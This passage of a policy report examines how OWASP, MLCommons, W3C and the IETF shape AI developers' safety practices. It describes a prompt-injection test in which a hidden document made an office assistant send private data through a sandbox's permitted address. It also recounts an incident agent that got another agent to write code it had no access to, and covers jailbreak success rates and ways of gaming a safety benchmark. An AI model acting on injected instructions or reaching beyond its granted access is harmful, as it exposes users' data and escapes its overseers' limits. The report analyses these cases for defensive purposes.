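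The 2026 edition of the LLM list is the first to draw a boundary between the two lists. The LLM list covers models used as components of an application, and the agentic list covers models that act. The mailbox assistant falls under the LLM list while it only summarises, but under both if its owner lets it answer messages, book travel and remember preferences from month to month. Most products that frontier developers now sell to businesses do at least some of this, so the two lists overlap a good deal, and the LLM list's entry on excessive agency refers readers to the agentic list.

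Two other OWASP efforts go beyond ranking risks. The Agent Control Standard, donated to the project in 2026, is meant to help companies enforce limits on agents while they run. An AI bill of materials lists the software behind an AI system so that a customer can check where the system's parts came from.

### What the developers' own documents show

The clearest case of a frontier developer citing OWASP is OpenAI's August 2026 guide for security chiefs at companies that deploy agents. It cites OWASP's agentic list and 2025 entry on excessive agency among the frameworks that people are extending to cover agents, alongside an individual Internet-Draft and work by NIST and Google. It also recommends OWASP's bill of materials for documenting an agent's software.

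The guide lists eight kinds of attack or failure to test for in a table. Several use OWASP's terms, including "tool misuse and excessive agency" and memory poisoning, though OpenAI calls the categories "illustrative, not a formal mapping". For test methods, the guide refers readers to Microsoft's STRIDE, a checklist for finding threats to a system, and to two catalogues of attackers' techniques from MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. OpenAI gets the "named" grade for this, but the guide's recommendations are for customers and do not commit OpenAI to anything in its own products.

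The evidence about Anthropic is less direct but goes further. Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026) is a security framework for companies that deploy agents. One of its principles is "least agency", which Sprinto, a compliance software vendor, credits to OWASP. BestHub's *Zero Trust for AI Agents* reports that the guide also takes its list of main threats from OWASP, and BestHub's summary of those threats closely resembles OWASP's agentic list. If these summaries are accurate, Anthropic also reaches "named". In *Zero risk isn't the job* (2026), Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, uses "least agency" without mentioning OWASP.

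The phrase "least agency" is weak evidence that OWASP influenced developers' conduct, because most of the idea is older and a developer might have arrived at the same controls without OWASP. Security engineers had long followed the principle of least privilege, under which a person or program gets only the permissions its job requires. *Zero Trust, Zero Citations*, a newsletter critical of Anthropic's guide, describes least agency as an extension of this principle that also limits what an agent may do once it has access and sets how closely a person watches it.

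According to Clinton, Anthropic has built controls of this kind into its products. Administrators of Claude Cowork, its assistant for office work, can remove individual actions from the agent's tools, so that it can draft a document but not send it. Clinton recommends that an agent that handles email and also reads web pages should only create drafts unless a person reviews them, which is OWASP's third remedy for the mailbox assistant. Anthropic therefore reaches "implemented" on least agency, by its own description.

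Clinton also describes an agent whose narrow permissions did not fully predict what it could do. Anthropic had built the agent to help with security incidents. It could read production logs but not change them, post in the company's chat system, and draft a report. In November 2025 the company moved the agent to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and changed nothing else. During an incident, the agent found the cause, noticed that the responsible engineer had not arrived, and used the chat system to ask another agent, which had access to the code, to write a fix. A person reviewed the fix before it went live.

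Clinton presents this as a success for the controls, because nothing changed in production without a person's approval. That is fair, but the incident is also evidence against judging each agent's permissions separately. Permission to post a message looked harmless while the only readers were people. Once another agent could read the message and act on it, the first agent could reach code that nobody had given it access to.

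An outside test of Cowork had a worse result. PromptArmor, a security firm, hid instructions in a harmless-looking document and placed it in a folder that the assistant could read. Cowork runs in a sandbox, a closed environment that restricts what a program can reach, but the sandbox allowed traffic to an Anthropic address, and the assistant sent private data out through it, according to VentureBeat. The attack worked against Claude Haiku and against Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. Clinton later called restrictions on outgoing traffic the strongest control against prompt injection, reasoning that they leave an attacker nowhere to send the data, but PromptArmor had found a route through the permitted address. Anthropic may have closed that route since, and PromptArmor supports the OWASP project and has a commercial interest in finding such flaws. Still, the test is a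 reason not to raise Anthropic's grade from "implemented" to "verified".

Google uses OWASP's term "excessive agency" in its advice to app developers. Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* warns that an attacker who controls a model inside an app could send messages, make purchases or change a phone's settings, and recommends restricting what the model can do. The shared term suggests that OWASP's category has spread to Google's developer documentation, but it isn't evidence of how Google restricts Gemini in its own products.

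Anthropic's published success rates for prompt injection attacks are the closest thing to a report of tests against the list, since prompt injection is the list's first risk. They can't show that a system complies with the list, because OWASP sets no acceptable rate. Anthropic also had a reason to measure the problem whether or not OWASP ranked it, since the researcher Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, before the list existed.

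### Pressure through customers

A company that buys an AI product can use OWASP's lists to ask how its supplier handles each risk. CyberSaint, which sells software for managing security risks, describes security teams using the lists to test AI systems, choose controls and document risks for auditors and boards. The developers' documents show that customers do ask about security. Clinton writes that Anthropic's compliance teams use AI agents to help answer security questionnaires, and he encourages readers to ask their suppliers to demonstrate the controls he recommends. OpenAI advises companies to request threat models and past security audits from the makers of tools that their agents use.

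This shows that a channel exists, but not that OWASP's questions are sent through it or that an answer has changed a frontier developer's product. A completed questionnaire is also closer to a pledge than to a measurement, because it contains the supplier's own statements. When an agent drafts the answers, even a long questionnaire takes the supplier very little effort.

Auditors mostly work from other documents. Clinton suggests that companies certified under ISO 27001, a standard for managing information security, add ISO 42001, its counterpart for AI, often with the same auditor. OWASP tries to connect its 2026 list to such programmes with an appendix that matches the ten risks to nine other frameworks. These include several from NIST and MITRE and three from OWASP itself, but not ISO 42001, so a company that wants to use the list in an ISO audit has to work out the connection another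 way.

OWASP's lists apply directly to frontier developers' own applications, such as Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's ChatGPT, so the argument that OWASP reaches these developers only through customers is partly wrong. The argument is more accurate for models sold as a service to other businesses. According to OpenAI, a provider that runs an agent for a customer does more of the work of securing the service and separating customers from one another. The customer still decides which data the agent can reach and how much authority it has, and whoever deploys an agent "remains responsible for the outcome".

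This division of labour gives developers an incentive to cite OWASP. The remedies for excessive agency are largely choices about tools and permissions, many of which customers make. In the formula for following a rule, the developer's cost C is small because someone else does much of the work. Browser makers were in a similar position with Certificate Transparency, but they could check every certificate and reject the bad ones. A model provider generally cannot see whether a customer's database login has more permissions than it needs.

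Evidence of the project's reach doesn't help settle how far companies comply with its lists. That evidence includes the size of its LinkedIn group, the more than 10,000 downloads of the 2026 list in its first 48 hours, and the slides on NIST's site in which OWASP presented the 2025 list. The download count doesn't show who downloaded the list or what they did with it.

### Sponsors who sell the remedies

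The stated purpose of OWASP's LLM list is to help teams decide what to work on first. OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* describes the list as an informational resource that imposes no rules or certification requirements. That is a reasonable purpose, but a ranking of risks isn't a specification, because two companies can't implement it in the same way. A developer's claim to "align with the OWASP Top 10" therefore has no fixed meaning, and an outsider can't prove it false. OWASP has other projects that aim to produce more precise texts. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview* reports that the Exchange contributes material to ISO standards and to the standards for the EU's AI Act through official partnerships.

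The project's funding raises a different concern, because most of the companies in OWASP's *Sponsors and Supporters* sell security products. They include Palo Alto Networks, Trend Micro, Snyk and HiddenLayer. The chief exception is ByteDance, TikTok's owner, whose crawler ignored robots.txt in Liu and colleagues' tests. OWASP (2024) launched the sponsorship programme alongside the 2025 edition. Sponsors get badges for their own marketing and their logos in every document the project issues. The project also publishes a directory of AI security products.

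Security companies gain if customers worry about the risks on the list. Trend Micro's *What are the OWASP Top 10 risks for LLMs?* explains the list to potential customers and mentions that the company is a Gold Sponsor. OWASP (2026) noted in March that larger companies had bought five former sponsors, including Lakera and Prompt Security, and took this as a sign that its frameworks help shape the market for AI security. It is odd for a neutral body to present this as an achievement. Wilson is chief AI and product officer at Exabeam, a security company, and sits on the project's board. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is*, advises reading Wilson's recommendations with both roles in mind.

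The project replies that sponsorship "does not impact project governance". OWASP's *Antitrust Policy for Board of Directors* (2025) also forbids members of its parent foundation's board to steer strategy or contracts in favour of any particular entity. That policy covers the foundation's directors, but a separate board and hundreds of contributors shape the AI lists.

The content of the list is a better defence than either statement. The main advice of the 2026 edition is to limit what a fooled model can reach, and a company can start doing that itself. Giving the mailbox assistant a read-only login, for example, costs almost nothing and requires no product from a sponsor. Some other recommendations are better for vendors. Wilson also wants a checkpoint that enforces policy between the model and other systems, which a company could build but many would buy.

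Bias could enter more easily through the ranking than through the remedies, since voters who sell protection against a risk may sincerely believe that it is the most urgent. Incident data is only a partial check because it makes up a quarter of the ranking's weight. The project could test for this bias by publishing the votes of people whose employers sell AI security products separately from everyone else's.

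## MLCommons and its safety benchmark

MLCommons, the consortium behind the AI industry's best-known speed tests, has built a safety test called AILuminate. It sends a chatbot thousands of harmful requests, counts the unacceptable answers, and grades the chatbot from Poor to Excellent based on the count. A scored test gives outsiders more to check than OWASP's list of risks does. MLCommons can run AILuminate on any chatbot that outsiders can use, even if the developer has never agreed to follow the benchmark.

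Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, describe how an open working group built version 1.0. Volunteers led eight workstreams, and the group made design decisions by consensus. Contractors handled most of the business and infrastructure decisions. The group held no public comment period, and it wrote the rules in American English to match American norms. Version 1.1 added French, according to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*

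### From prompt to grade

The benchmark covers twelve categories of hazard. Five involve physical harm: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons such as nerve gas. Five involve other kinds of harm: non-violent crimes, hate, defamation, privacy and intellectual property. The last two, sexual content and specialised advice, cause trouble only in some settings, so a company can leave them out if they don't apply.

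A written standard defines what counts as an unacceptable answer in each category. A chatbot may explain what a cluster bomb is but may not help anyone build one. It may repeat general facts that a search engine would find, and it may write a story in which one bank robber encourages another. Medical, legal, financial and electoral advice needs only a disclaimer. The raters do not check whether the advice is right, so a chatbot could pass if it gave bad medical advice and told the user to see a doctor.

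MLCommons hired three suppliers to write 24,000 English prompts and divided them into two sets, each with 1,000 prompts per category. Developers can practise on one set. MLCommons has published a tenth of it and supplies the rest on request. It keeps the other set secret for official grading, because a developer that knew the prompts could train a model to handle them and little else. Some prompts imitate a naive user who asks for something harmful outright, and others imitate a user who knows a simple trick, such as claiming to be an AI safety researcher. None imitate an expert who adapts to the model's replies.

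A panel of language models judges the answers, since human raters would be slow and their verdicts hard to repeat. To train the panel, MLCommons hired two companies to label sample answers. Three people rated each one, and the majority decided. The project also adjusts how readily each judge calls an answer unsafe, using the judge's entropy, a measure of its uncertainty:

H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the probability that the judge gives to each of its two verdicts, safe and unsafe. With natural logarithms, a judge that gives one verdict a probability of 99 percent has an entropy of about 0.06, and one split 60 to 40 has an entropy of about 0.67. Judges tend to be more accurate when their entropy is low. MLCommons keeps secret which models it uses and how it combines their verdicts. Otherwise a developer could use the same panel to filter its chatbot's answers and get a perfect score without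 making the chatbot perfectly safe.

The grade depends on the share of answers that violate the standard. For a model that gives U violating answers out of N, the score S and the ratio S* are

S = 100 × U / N

S* = S / S(reference)

MLCommons bases the reference on open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. It takes the two that do best on the test and uses the worse of their scores.

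Suppose that the best two small models give 1,080 and 1,200 violating answers to the 12,000 secret prompts, which is 9 and 10 percent. The reference score is 10 percent. Northmoor, the invented developer, submits a model that gives 480 violating answers, or 4 percent. Its ratio is 4 / 10 = 0.4, which earns a Very Good. The other grades would need these counts:

| Grade | Rule | Violating answers out of 12,000, with a 10 percent reference |
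|---|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1 percent of all answers | 12 or fewer |
| Very Good | At most half the reference rate | 13 to 600 |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate | 601 to 1,799 |
| Fair | At least 1.5 but less than 3 times the reference rate | 1,800 to 3,599 |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference rate | 3,600 or more |

Ghosh and colleagues found that the judges' mistakes were the largest source of uncertainty they observed. The panel aims to miss as few unsafe answers as possible, so it wrongly flags many safe ones. Ghosh and colleagues argue that this bias has little effect on the grades because it also inflates the reference score. That holds for models close to the reference but less well for much safer ones. If the judges wrongly flagged 4 percent of safe answers and missed no unsafe ones, a model that gave unsafe answers 1 percent of the time would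 score about 5 percent, and a reference that did so 6 percent of the time would score about 9.8 percent. The true ratio is 0.17, but the measured ratio is 0.51, so the model would get a Good instead of a Very Good. Even a perfectly safe model could not reach Excellent with these judges unless human reviewers corrected their mistakes.

### Results for named models

MLCommons ran the tests itself, in some cases through the interfaces that developers sell to customers. It chose Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI because the public was most interested in them, and sponsoring companies could ask to have their models included. According to MLCommons (2025), the companies did not see the secret prompts or the judging panel beforehand. However, testing a model through its developer's interface sends the prompts to the developer, and this leak is hard to prevent. Ghosh and colleagues list it among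 the ways the benchmark could become unreliable. According to *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), that list grew out of problems the team had found in an earlier version.

Some of the companies also had staff in the working group. Google and Meta employees co-wrote the benchmark's paper, and KMWorld's *MLCommons introduces AILuminate an important benchmark to measure the safety of LLMs* mentions technical experts from Microsoft. The grades below come from MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*.

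| Developer | Staff in the project | Grades |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No authors | Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet: Very Good |
| Google | Several authors, including one of the three chairs | Gemma 2 9b: Very Good; Gemini 1.5 Pro: Good |
| Meta | Several authors | Llama 3.1 405B and Llama 3.1 8b: Good |
| Microsoft | Technical experts, but no authors | Phi 3.5 MoE: Very Good; Phi 3.5 Mini: Good |
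| OpenAI | No authors; the paper thanks one employee | GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini: Good |
| xAI | No authors | None |

Helping develop the benchmark doesn't seem to have improved any company's grade. Anthropic had no authors on the paper and did at least as well as any other company, while Google's largest model on the list did worse than its small one. This is a useful check on the suspicion of favoritism, since Google employee Peter Mattson is MLCommons' president and chairs the working group with two academics.

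GPT-4o's grade of Good means that it gave roughly as many violating answers as a small, free model. The test does distinguish weak systems from strong ones, since it gave a Poor to OLMo, an older model from a non-profit that MLCommons included as a control. Mistral Large was graded Fair without its moderation filter and Good with it, so a grade applies to a particular configuration and may not hold for the same model in another company's product.

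These results are independent measurements, as the "verified" grade requires, but they don't show that any developer adopted the norm, because MLCommons didn't need anyone's agreement to run the test. The results are also old, since every frontier model in the table dates from 2024 and the companies have replaced them several times.

### Under jailbreak prompts

The *AI Index Report 2026*, Stanford HAI's annual survey of AI, reports that leading models generally earned ratings of Good or Very Good on AILuminate under ordinary use but did worse when testers tried to jailbreak them with prompts intended to get them to ignore their safety training.

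MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* reports tests of 39 systems, first with plain harmful prompts and then with jailbreaks. Thirty-five got a lower grade in the second test. Of these, 29 dropped by one grade and six by two, including five that went from Good to Poor. The other four kept their grade but scored lower. The boundaries between grades are 7.7, 23.1 and 46.3 percent of answers violating the standard, which implies a reference score of about 15.4 percent. A system that fell from Good to Poor therefore went from violating the standard in less than a quarter of its answers to violating it in at least 46 percent.

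MLCommons replaced every system's name with a number, so these results can't show which frontier developer's models resist jailbreaks best. It says it hides names and focuses on open-weight models while a benchmark is in development. It had planned to release version 1.0 of the jailbreak test in the first quarter of 2026, but in June its website still offered version 0.5 as a draft. It also warned that the judges' error rates in this version were not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions.

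Fixed prompts probably understate what a determined attacker can do. In a study for the benchmark, the testing firm PRISM Eval repeatedly rewrote its prompts in response to a model's answers, and their success rate rose from 8 to 78 percent in fewer than five rounds. Techniques that worked on one model often failed on another, so testing every model with the same attacks may miss some models' weaknesses.

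### What developers choose to report

A developer that valued its AILuminate grade would presumably publish it. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) studied which benchmark results companies publish. They read the announcements for 139 models released in 2025 by 11 major developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. They recorded the 231 benchmarks mentioned and classified each by what its creators said it measured.

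None of the 231 benchmarks measured safety. The companies mostly advertised ability in mathematics, coding and general reasoning. They seldom agreed on which benchmarks to use, since 63.2 percent appeared in only one developer's announcements. Even the most popular, a 2025 mathematics competition, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements. Developers had wholly or partly created 36 of the benchmarks they used to test their own models.

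Baack and colleagues left out system cards, where developers usually put their safety results, so their study shows only what companies use to sell a model. Stanford HAI's report provides some of the missing evidence. It lists nine benchmarks for safety and related qualities, such as bias, and marks which ones have reported results for each of seven leading models. Most of the table is empty, and only Claude Opus 4.5 has results on more than two of the nine. The other models include GPT-5.2, Gemini 3, Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4.1. AILuminate is not among the nine benchmarks, so its scores are unlikely to be common in the system cards of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI, though one of them could have reported a score that the table does not cover.

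Stanford HAI notes that developers run many safety tests of their own but rarely disclose results on common benchmarks that outsiders could compare, so the empty cells don't mean that developers skip safety testing. The problem is older than AILuminate. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) noted in *HELM Safety* that researchers had published 102 safety benchmarks since 2018 and that developers of leading models had used only 12 of them. Several members of that team also worked on AILuminate, so they knew that developers might not use a new benchmark either.

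Improving the benchmark's quality may not be enough to change this. Baack and colleagues found that developers kept advertising results on Humanity's Last Exam, a popular test of expert knowledge, after reviewers reported that published research contradicted about 29 percent of its text-only chemistry and biology answers. More than 60 percent of the mentions in their study came after that report. If developers keep using a flawed benchmark because rivals and customers recognise it, they have little reason to use a rigorous one that few people recognise.

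On this evidence, no frontier developer has clearly earned even the "named" grade for AILuminate. Google and Microsoft come closest because they back MLCommons' new assurance programme, but supporting it does not commit a company to publishing its models' benchmark grades.

### Why chip makers submit and model developers don't

Companies readily take part in MLPerf, the MLCommons benchmark that measures how fast computer systems train and run AI models. Hardware makers run the tests on their own machines and submit the results, which competing submitters can examine before publication. MLPerf began in 2018 and has produced more than 72,000 results, according to MLCommons' *Better AI for Everyone*.

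Buyers can use these results to compare hardware. If two servers have the same price but one trains a model in 60 minutes and the other in 90, a customer needs a third fewer of the faster machines to do the same work. Red Hat, a software company that helped found MLCommons, expected demand for benchmark results to grow among customers, hardware makers and academics. In the formula for following a rule, a good score brings in sales and a chip maker that stays away loses some, and those amounts exceed the cost of running the test.

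Companies find it harder to profit from a good safety grade. Suppose one chatbot gives violating answers to 4 percent of harmful requests and another to 9 percent. A bank choosing between them for customer service may receive hardly any such requests, and it can add its own filters. The people most at risk, such as a teenager asking about self-harm or the victim of a scam, often don't choose the product. A company buying a model may therefore care more about its price and ability than its safety grade.

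The grades also give developers little to advertise. A grade of Good ranks a company's most expensive model no higher than a small free one, and many competitors have the same grade. Ghosh and colleagues say that a company may not advertise a grade if it has since changed the model's weights, system prompt or safety features, and that results from an outdated version of the benchmark must be labelled obsolete. Those rules protect buyers, but they make a grade short-lived for companies that release new models every few months. MLCommons can punish cheating by publicly correcting the record or permanently banning a system, but a ban matters little to a company that never publishes its grade.

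In February, MLCommons (2026) announced the AILuminate Global Assurance Program, which would give buyers more reason to ask developers for safety results. Google, Microsoft, the chip maker Qualcomm and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG back the programme. Developers would run private benchmarks before releasing a model, first for practice and then for an official result. A simple risk label would summarise the results for buyers, and MLCommons suggests that companies use the benchmarks and labels to vet suppliers.

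This copies an important part of MLPerf, since developers would submit their own models. It could also copy a weakness, because companies that can choose whether to publish their results tend to publish the good ones. The announcement mostly describes future plans, and it does not say whether a developer could keep a bad official result private. A risk label would probably need large buyers to require it in their contracts, as banks did with the card companies' security standard. KPMG's support may help, since its clients already pay it for advice on risk, though KPMG also stands to earn fees from checking compliance.

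### What a high grade leaves out

AILuminate tests one answer to one request at a time. Harm can also build up over a long conversation, and an AI agent can cause harm through its actions without writing anything objectionable. The mailbox assistant in OWASP's example might refuse every request in AILuminate and still forward private email to a thief. MLCommons accepts that the test is limited, and its working group has a team developing a standard for agent reliability, according to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*. Neither helps a buyer who needs to judge an agent today.

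The test also measures whether a model will help with something dangerous, but provides little evidence of how much help it could give. A model that knows no chemistry can easily pass the weapons category. In a small trial with images, Ghosh and colleagues similarly found that some open models looked safe only because they had misunderstood the request. Developers test for dangerous capabilities separately, as part of their own safety frameworks. The twelve categories still matter for the harms that ordinary chatbot users face, but a "Very Good" rating is poor evidence about the catastrophic risks in California's law.

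A model that refused every request would also get an Excellent, because a refusal never violates the standard. MLCommons discourages changes that raise a model's score more than they improve its safety, and forbids developers to train a model to selectively refuse whole topics. Testing harmless requests as well would make excessive refusals easier to catch. HELM Safety, a separate group of safety benchmarks run by Stanford researchers, includes such a test.

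The grades may also stop distinguishing between good models. On HELM Safety, most models released in 2024 and 2025 scored between 0.90 and 0.98 out of 1, which leaves little room to compare them. AILuminate is partly protected against this because no system had earned an Excellent on version 1.0, and the reference should get harder to beat as small models improve. But if the reference changes, a Good from 2024 and a Good from 2027 would describe different rates of violation, so the raw percentages would be a better guide to progress over time than the grades.

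### A place in ISO standards

MLCommons can also influence developers through formal standards bodies. It reports that two ISO/IEC standards on testing AI systems cite its benchmarks as examples of standardised testing. ISO/IEC 42119-2 covers testing techniques, and ISO/IEC 42119-3 covers analysis of whether a system meets its requirements and suits its purpose. MLCommons doesn't specify whether the standards cite AILuminate or MLPerf.

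Citing a benchmark as an example is much weaker than requiring it. A company can follow either standard using another benchmark, and nothing in MLCommons' account suggests that the company would have to report a grade.

MLCommons is also helping to write ISO/IEC 42119-8, on what makes a good benchmark, and ISO/IEC 42003, guidance for companies on putting ISO/IEC 42001 into practice. The guidance could matter more. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how a company manages its AI systems but sets no measured level of safety, so an auditor can certify the company's procedures without learning how often its chatbot gives dangerous answers. If the new guidance recommends regular benchmark tests, auditors may start asking for the results, and AILuminate would be one of the few available tests with a published standard and secret questions.

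## Protocols for AI agents at W3C and the IETF

AILuminate scores what a chatbot writes. An AI agent also takes actions such as logging in to accounts, making bookings and paying for things, often through software that another company runs. The agent and that software need a protocol, a shared set of rules for exchanging messages. The protocol largely determines whether the other company can tell who sent the agent and what that person allowed it to do.

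In the IETF's *Agentic AI communications* (2026), Cisco engineer Cullen Jennings gives the example of a traveller who asks an assistant to book a restaurant in Shenzhen. To work with a booking company's agent, the assistant has to find it and learn what it offers, which engineers call discovery. Both agents then have to prove their identities. The assistant also has to show what the traveller has authorised, perhaps a table for two on Tuesday with no deposit, without handing over a password that would allow much more.

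If discovery fails, the traveller doesn't get a table, but if the checks on identity or permission fail, a stranger may spend the traveller's money. Discovery is therefore mostly about interoperability, while rules on identity and permission are safety norms, though they mainly protect people from fraud and loss of privacy. These rules also bear on severe harm in one respect, because California's definition of catastrophic risk covers serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and a record of what a person authorised is one way to check for oversight.

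### The W3C agent group

W3C's AI Agent Protocol Community Group opened in May 2025 and had a first draft by August. Gaowei Chang and Song Xu chair the group. Its scope covers how agents find one another, negotiate roles, authenticate across organisations, describe their abilities and encrypt their messages.

The group's mailing list was quiet for its first 17 months, with 194 messages in total and never more than 20 in one month, according to W3C's *public-agentprotocol@w3.org Mail Archives*. Some of those messages weren't discussion. Three of the four sent in June 2026 were calendar notices, one of them cancelling a meeting, as W3C's *public-agentprotocol@w3.org from June 2026* (2026) shows. The list then carried 132 messages in October 2026 and at least 74 in November, more in two months than in the previous 17. The counts don't show whether new people had joined or a few people were arguing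 at length.

No frontier developer is visibly taking part. W3C's *public-agentprotocol@w3.org from October 2025* (2025) lists the people who posted in the first half of that month, including Kaliya Young, a digital identity specialist, and George Fletcher of the consultancy Practical Identity. None of those listed is identifiable as a frontier developer's employee. Some could still work for one, because people can post from personal addresses and most don't state an employer.

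The group has also discussed Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for communication between agents that Google, a frontier developer, launched in April 2025 and gave to the Linux Foundation that June. Notes that Chang (2025) sent to the list in November describe a discussion of applying OpenID Federation to A2A so that organisations could vouch for one another's systems. According to Chang (2025), one participant at the December meeting said that both agents in a transaction must authenticate, because otherwise an attacker could sit between them and impersonate each to the other.

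### One author's proposal

Larry Lewis proposed the Agent Trust Protocol group to fill the security and privacy gaps in the agent group's plan. The new group needed five supporters, but no sponsor or working software, and it launched before it had chosen a chair.

The proposal listed by W3C includes a new kind of identifier for agents, protected by two digital signatures. One uses today's elliptic-curve method and the other uses a method that should withstand quantum computers, so if the recipient checks both, a forger would have to break both. An agent could also use a different identifier with each partner, which would stop two shops from combining their records of the same customer.

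The plan also includes a trust score for each agent, based on signed credentials. This is harder to deliver, because a signature proves who issued a credential but not that the issuer checked anything. Banks and browser makers became useful judges of trust because they had a stake in the result and could refuse service, and the new group has neither advantage. It does plan a conformance test suite, which would make any later claim of support testable.

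Other individuals also proposed approaches to agent identity. W3C's *Proposed Group* (2026) sought supporters in April for an Agent Identity Registry Protocol group. In June, the only substantive message on the agent group's list was Disha Gupta's concept draft for another approach. Low barriers let outsiders propose ideas, but they also spread a few volunteers across several overlapping texts.

### The IETF's dispute over scope

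The IETF has attracted more people and companies. In July 2025 it sent an individual draft for an "agent://" web address to an exploratory session that could not form a working group, according to IETF (2025). In November about 125 people attended a side meeting that Jennings and Jonathan Rosenberg held in Montreal, and roughly as many joined online. At another side meeting, in March 2026, about 100 people discussed gaps in agent security.

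By July 2026 the IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)* listed twelve related drafts, all written by individuals. They contain fewer than twelve separate ideas, because Rosenberg's newer draft replaced one of the others and two of Jennings's share a title. Those two describe how to carry Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) over a newer method of moving data across the internet.

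On 23 July 2026 the IETF held a session in Vienna to decide whether to create a working group on agent communication. IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) records a show of hands on eight questions, including these:

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
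| Should a group form with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Would you write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Would you implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

The minutes are a draft that co-chair Orie Steele compiled with an AI agent from human note-takers' records, the chat and the slides. The show of hands was not binding, because the IETF settles such questions on its mailing lists.

If the same 210 people answered the questions about scope and the charter, at least 68 of them (154 + 124 − 210) rejected the scope but still wanted a group with that charter. One proponent, Laurent Ciavaglia of Nokia, explained this apparent contradiction by saying that asking whether a scope is correct is different from asking whether it is complete. The last two rows, which matter more for uptake, show that many more people offered to write the protocol than to build it.

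The proponents, from Nokia, China Mobile, Huawei, Cisco and Alibaba, wanted a session layer that would keep track of a long task while agents join, drop out or switch from text to speech. Santosh Pallagatti of the security company Zscaler asked why the people behind MCP and A2A, which already manage sessions at scale, would rebuild on top of a new IETF layer. Maxwell Gerber of Twilio pointed out that the next version of MCP would remove sessions from the protocol. Ted Hardie suggested a narrower purpose, passing context safely between organisations, and several speakers supported it.

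Stephen Farrell of Trinity College Dublin raised the main safety objection. He said agents would have to pass complicated authorisation data along a chain of other agents, which nobody had yet shown they could do safely. He preferred to wait for someone else to produce a working demonstration. Jennings agreed that some uses may have no reasonably secure solution today, but saw that as a reason to do the work at the IETF, where reviewers are strict about security.

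The proposed group would have left most safety questions to others anyway. Suresh Krishnan of Cisco expected the group that maintains OAuth, a widely used system for giving programs limited access to accounts, to handle what an agent may do. The charter put "AI agent behavioral security" out of scope. Altanai Bisht, also of Cisco, objected that the protocol could at least emit signals that help applications detect misuse. Naveed Ihsanullah of Identity Digital asked who would record an agent's long-term owner, since credentials expire and an audit is only useful if it identifies someone responsible.

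Few people from frontier developers attended. The IETF's attendance list has three people each from Google, Meta and Microsoft, two from Anthropic, one from OpenAI and none from xAI. That is 12 of 368 attendees, while Huawei had about 30. Many attendees did not state an affiliation, so 12 is a minimum.

A separate effort on agent discovery moved faster because its scope was narrower. Its session took place two days before the vote on agent communication, and its charter was approved by 22 October. IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026) limits the working group to how a client finds an agent's address and basic public details, and excludes managing agents' identities and evaluating whether to trust them. At the July session, Eric Rescorla, an internet security engineer, complained in the chat that the group would "have no plan to solve anything difficult" (IETF, 2026).

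The discovery and communication groups largely left auditing aside, but it was the subject of a separate exploratory session in November. Nick Steele, who had attended in July as an OpenAI employee, had five minutes on the IETF's agenda to describe a use case about auditing audio and text.

### Signed requests from bots

The IETF's most developed work on agent identity is Web Bot Auth, which applies to any automated visitor to a website. The IETF announced the working group on 23 October 2025 (*WG Action*, 2025). Flanagan (2026) points out in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* that authenticating crawlers is outside the remit of the group working on the AI-training signal, and that Web Bot Auth takes it up.

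Websites have mostly had to believe the name a bot gives, or compare its IP address with a published list. Under the new approach, a company creates a pair of keys and publishes one at a known web address. Its bot uses the other, private key to sign part of each request, including the name of the site it is visiting and the signature's expiry time. The site fetches the published key and checks the signature. A bot without the private key can't produce a valid signature, and a copied signature won't work on another site or after it expires.

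This would have helped the researchers who tested xAI's fetcher, whose requests looked like those of ordinary Mac browsers. But signatures identify only the bots that choose to sign, and they don't show that those bots behave well. A crawler could sign every request and still ignore robots.txt, though the site would then know whom to block or complain to.

Since 2025, OpenAI has signed the requests its ChatGPT agent makes when it browses websites for users. This counts as "implemented" for one product, and any site the agent visits can check the signature itself.

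The rule could become hard to refuse if large networks such as Cloudflare admitted only signed bots. The group's *DRAFT Charter* warned against new "choke points" of this kind around bot identity. A small search engine or an academic crawler could lose access to much of the web if it failed to satisfy a few gatekeepers. Under the same draft, the group was to send the authentication specification to the IETF's steering group by April 2026. In October, Flanagan still described the group as working on the specification.

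### The Model Context Protocol

Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 without first taking it to an open standards group. The protocol connects an AI application to outside tools and data. A program called an MCP server offers tools, such as "read calendar" or "create event". The application gets a list of tools from the server, passes it to the model, and sends the server a request when the model picks one. A company can build one server that works with every application that supports the protocol.

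OpenAI adopted MCP in March 2025, and Google and Microsoft backed it within about two months. In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it had founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block under the Linux Foundation. Anyone may propose a change to the protocol, but its existing maintainers kept control of technical decisions. This is closer to how an open-source project works than to the IETF's rough consensus. The foundation's October 2026 conference has MCP in its name (Linux Foundation, *Schedule*, 2026).

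The first version had no standard way for a server on the internet to check who was calling. Anthropic and the other maintainers added one in March 2025, based on OAuth. Suppose Northmoor's assistant wants to read a user's calendar through an MCP server:

1. The assistant contacts the server, which refuses and replies with the address of a document about its login service.
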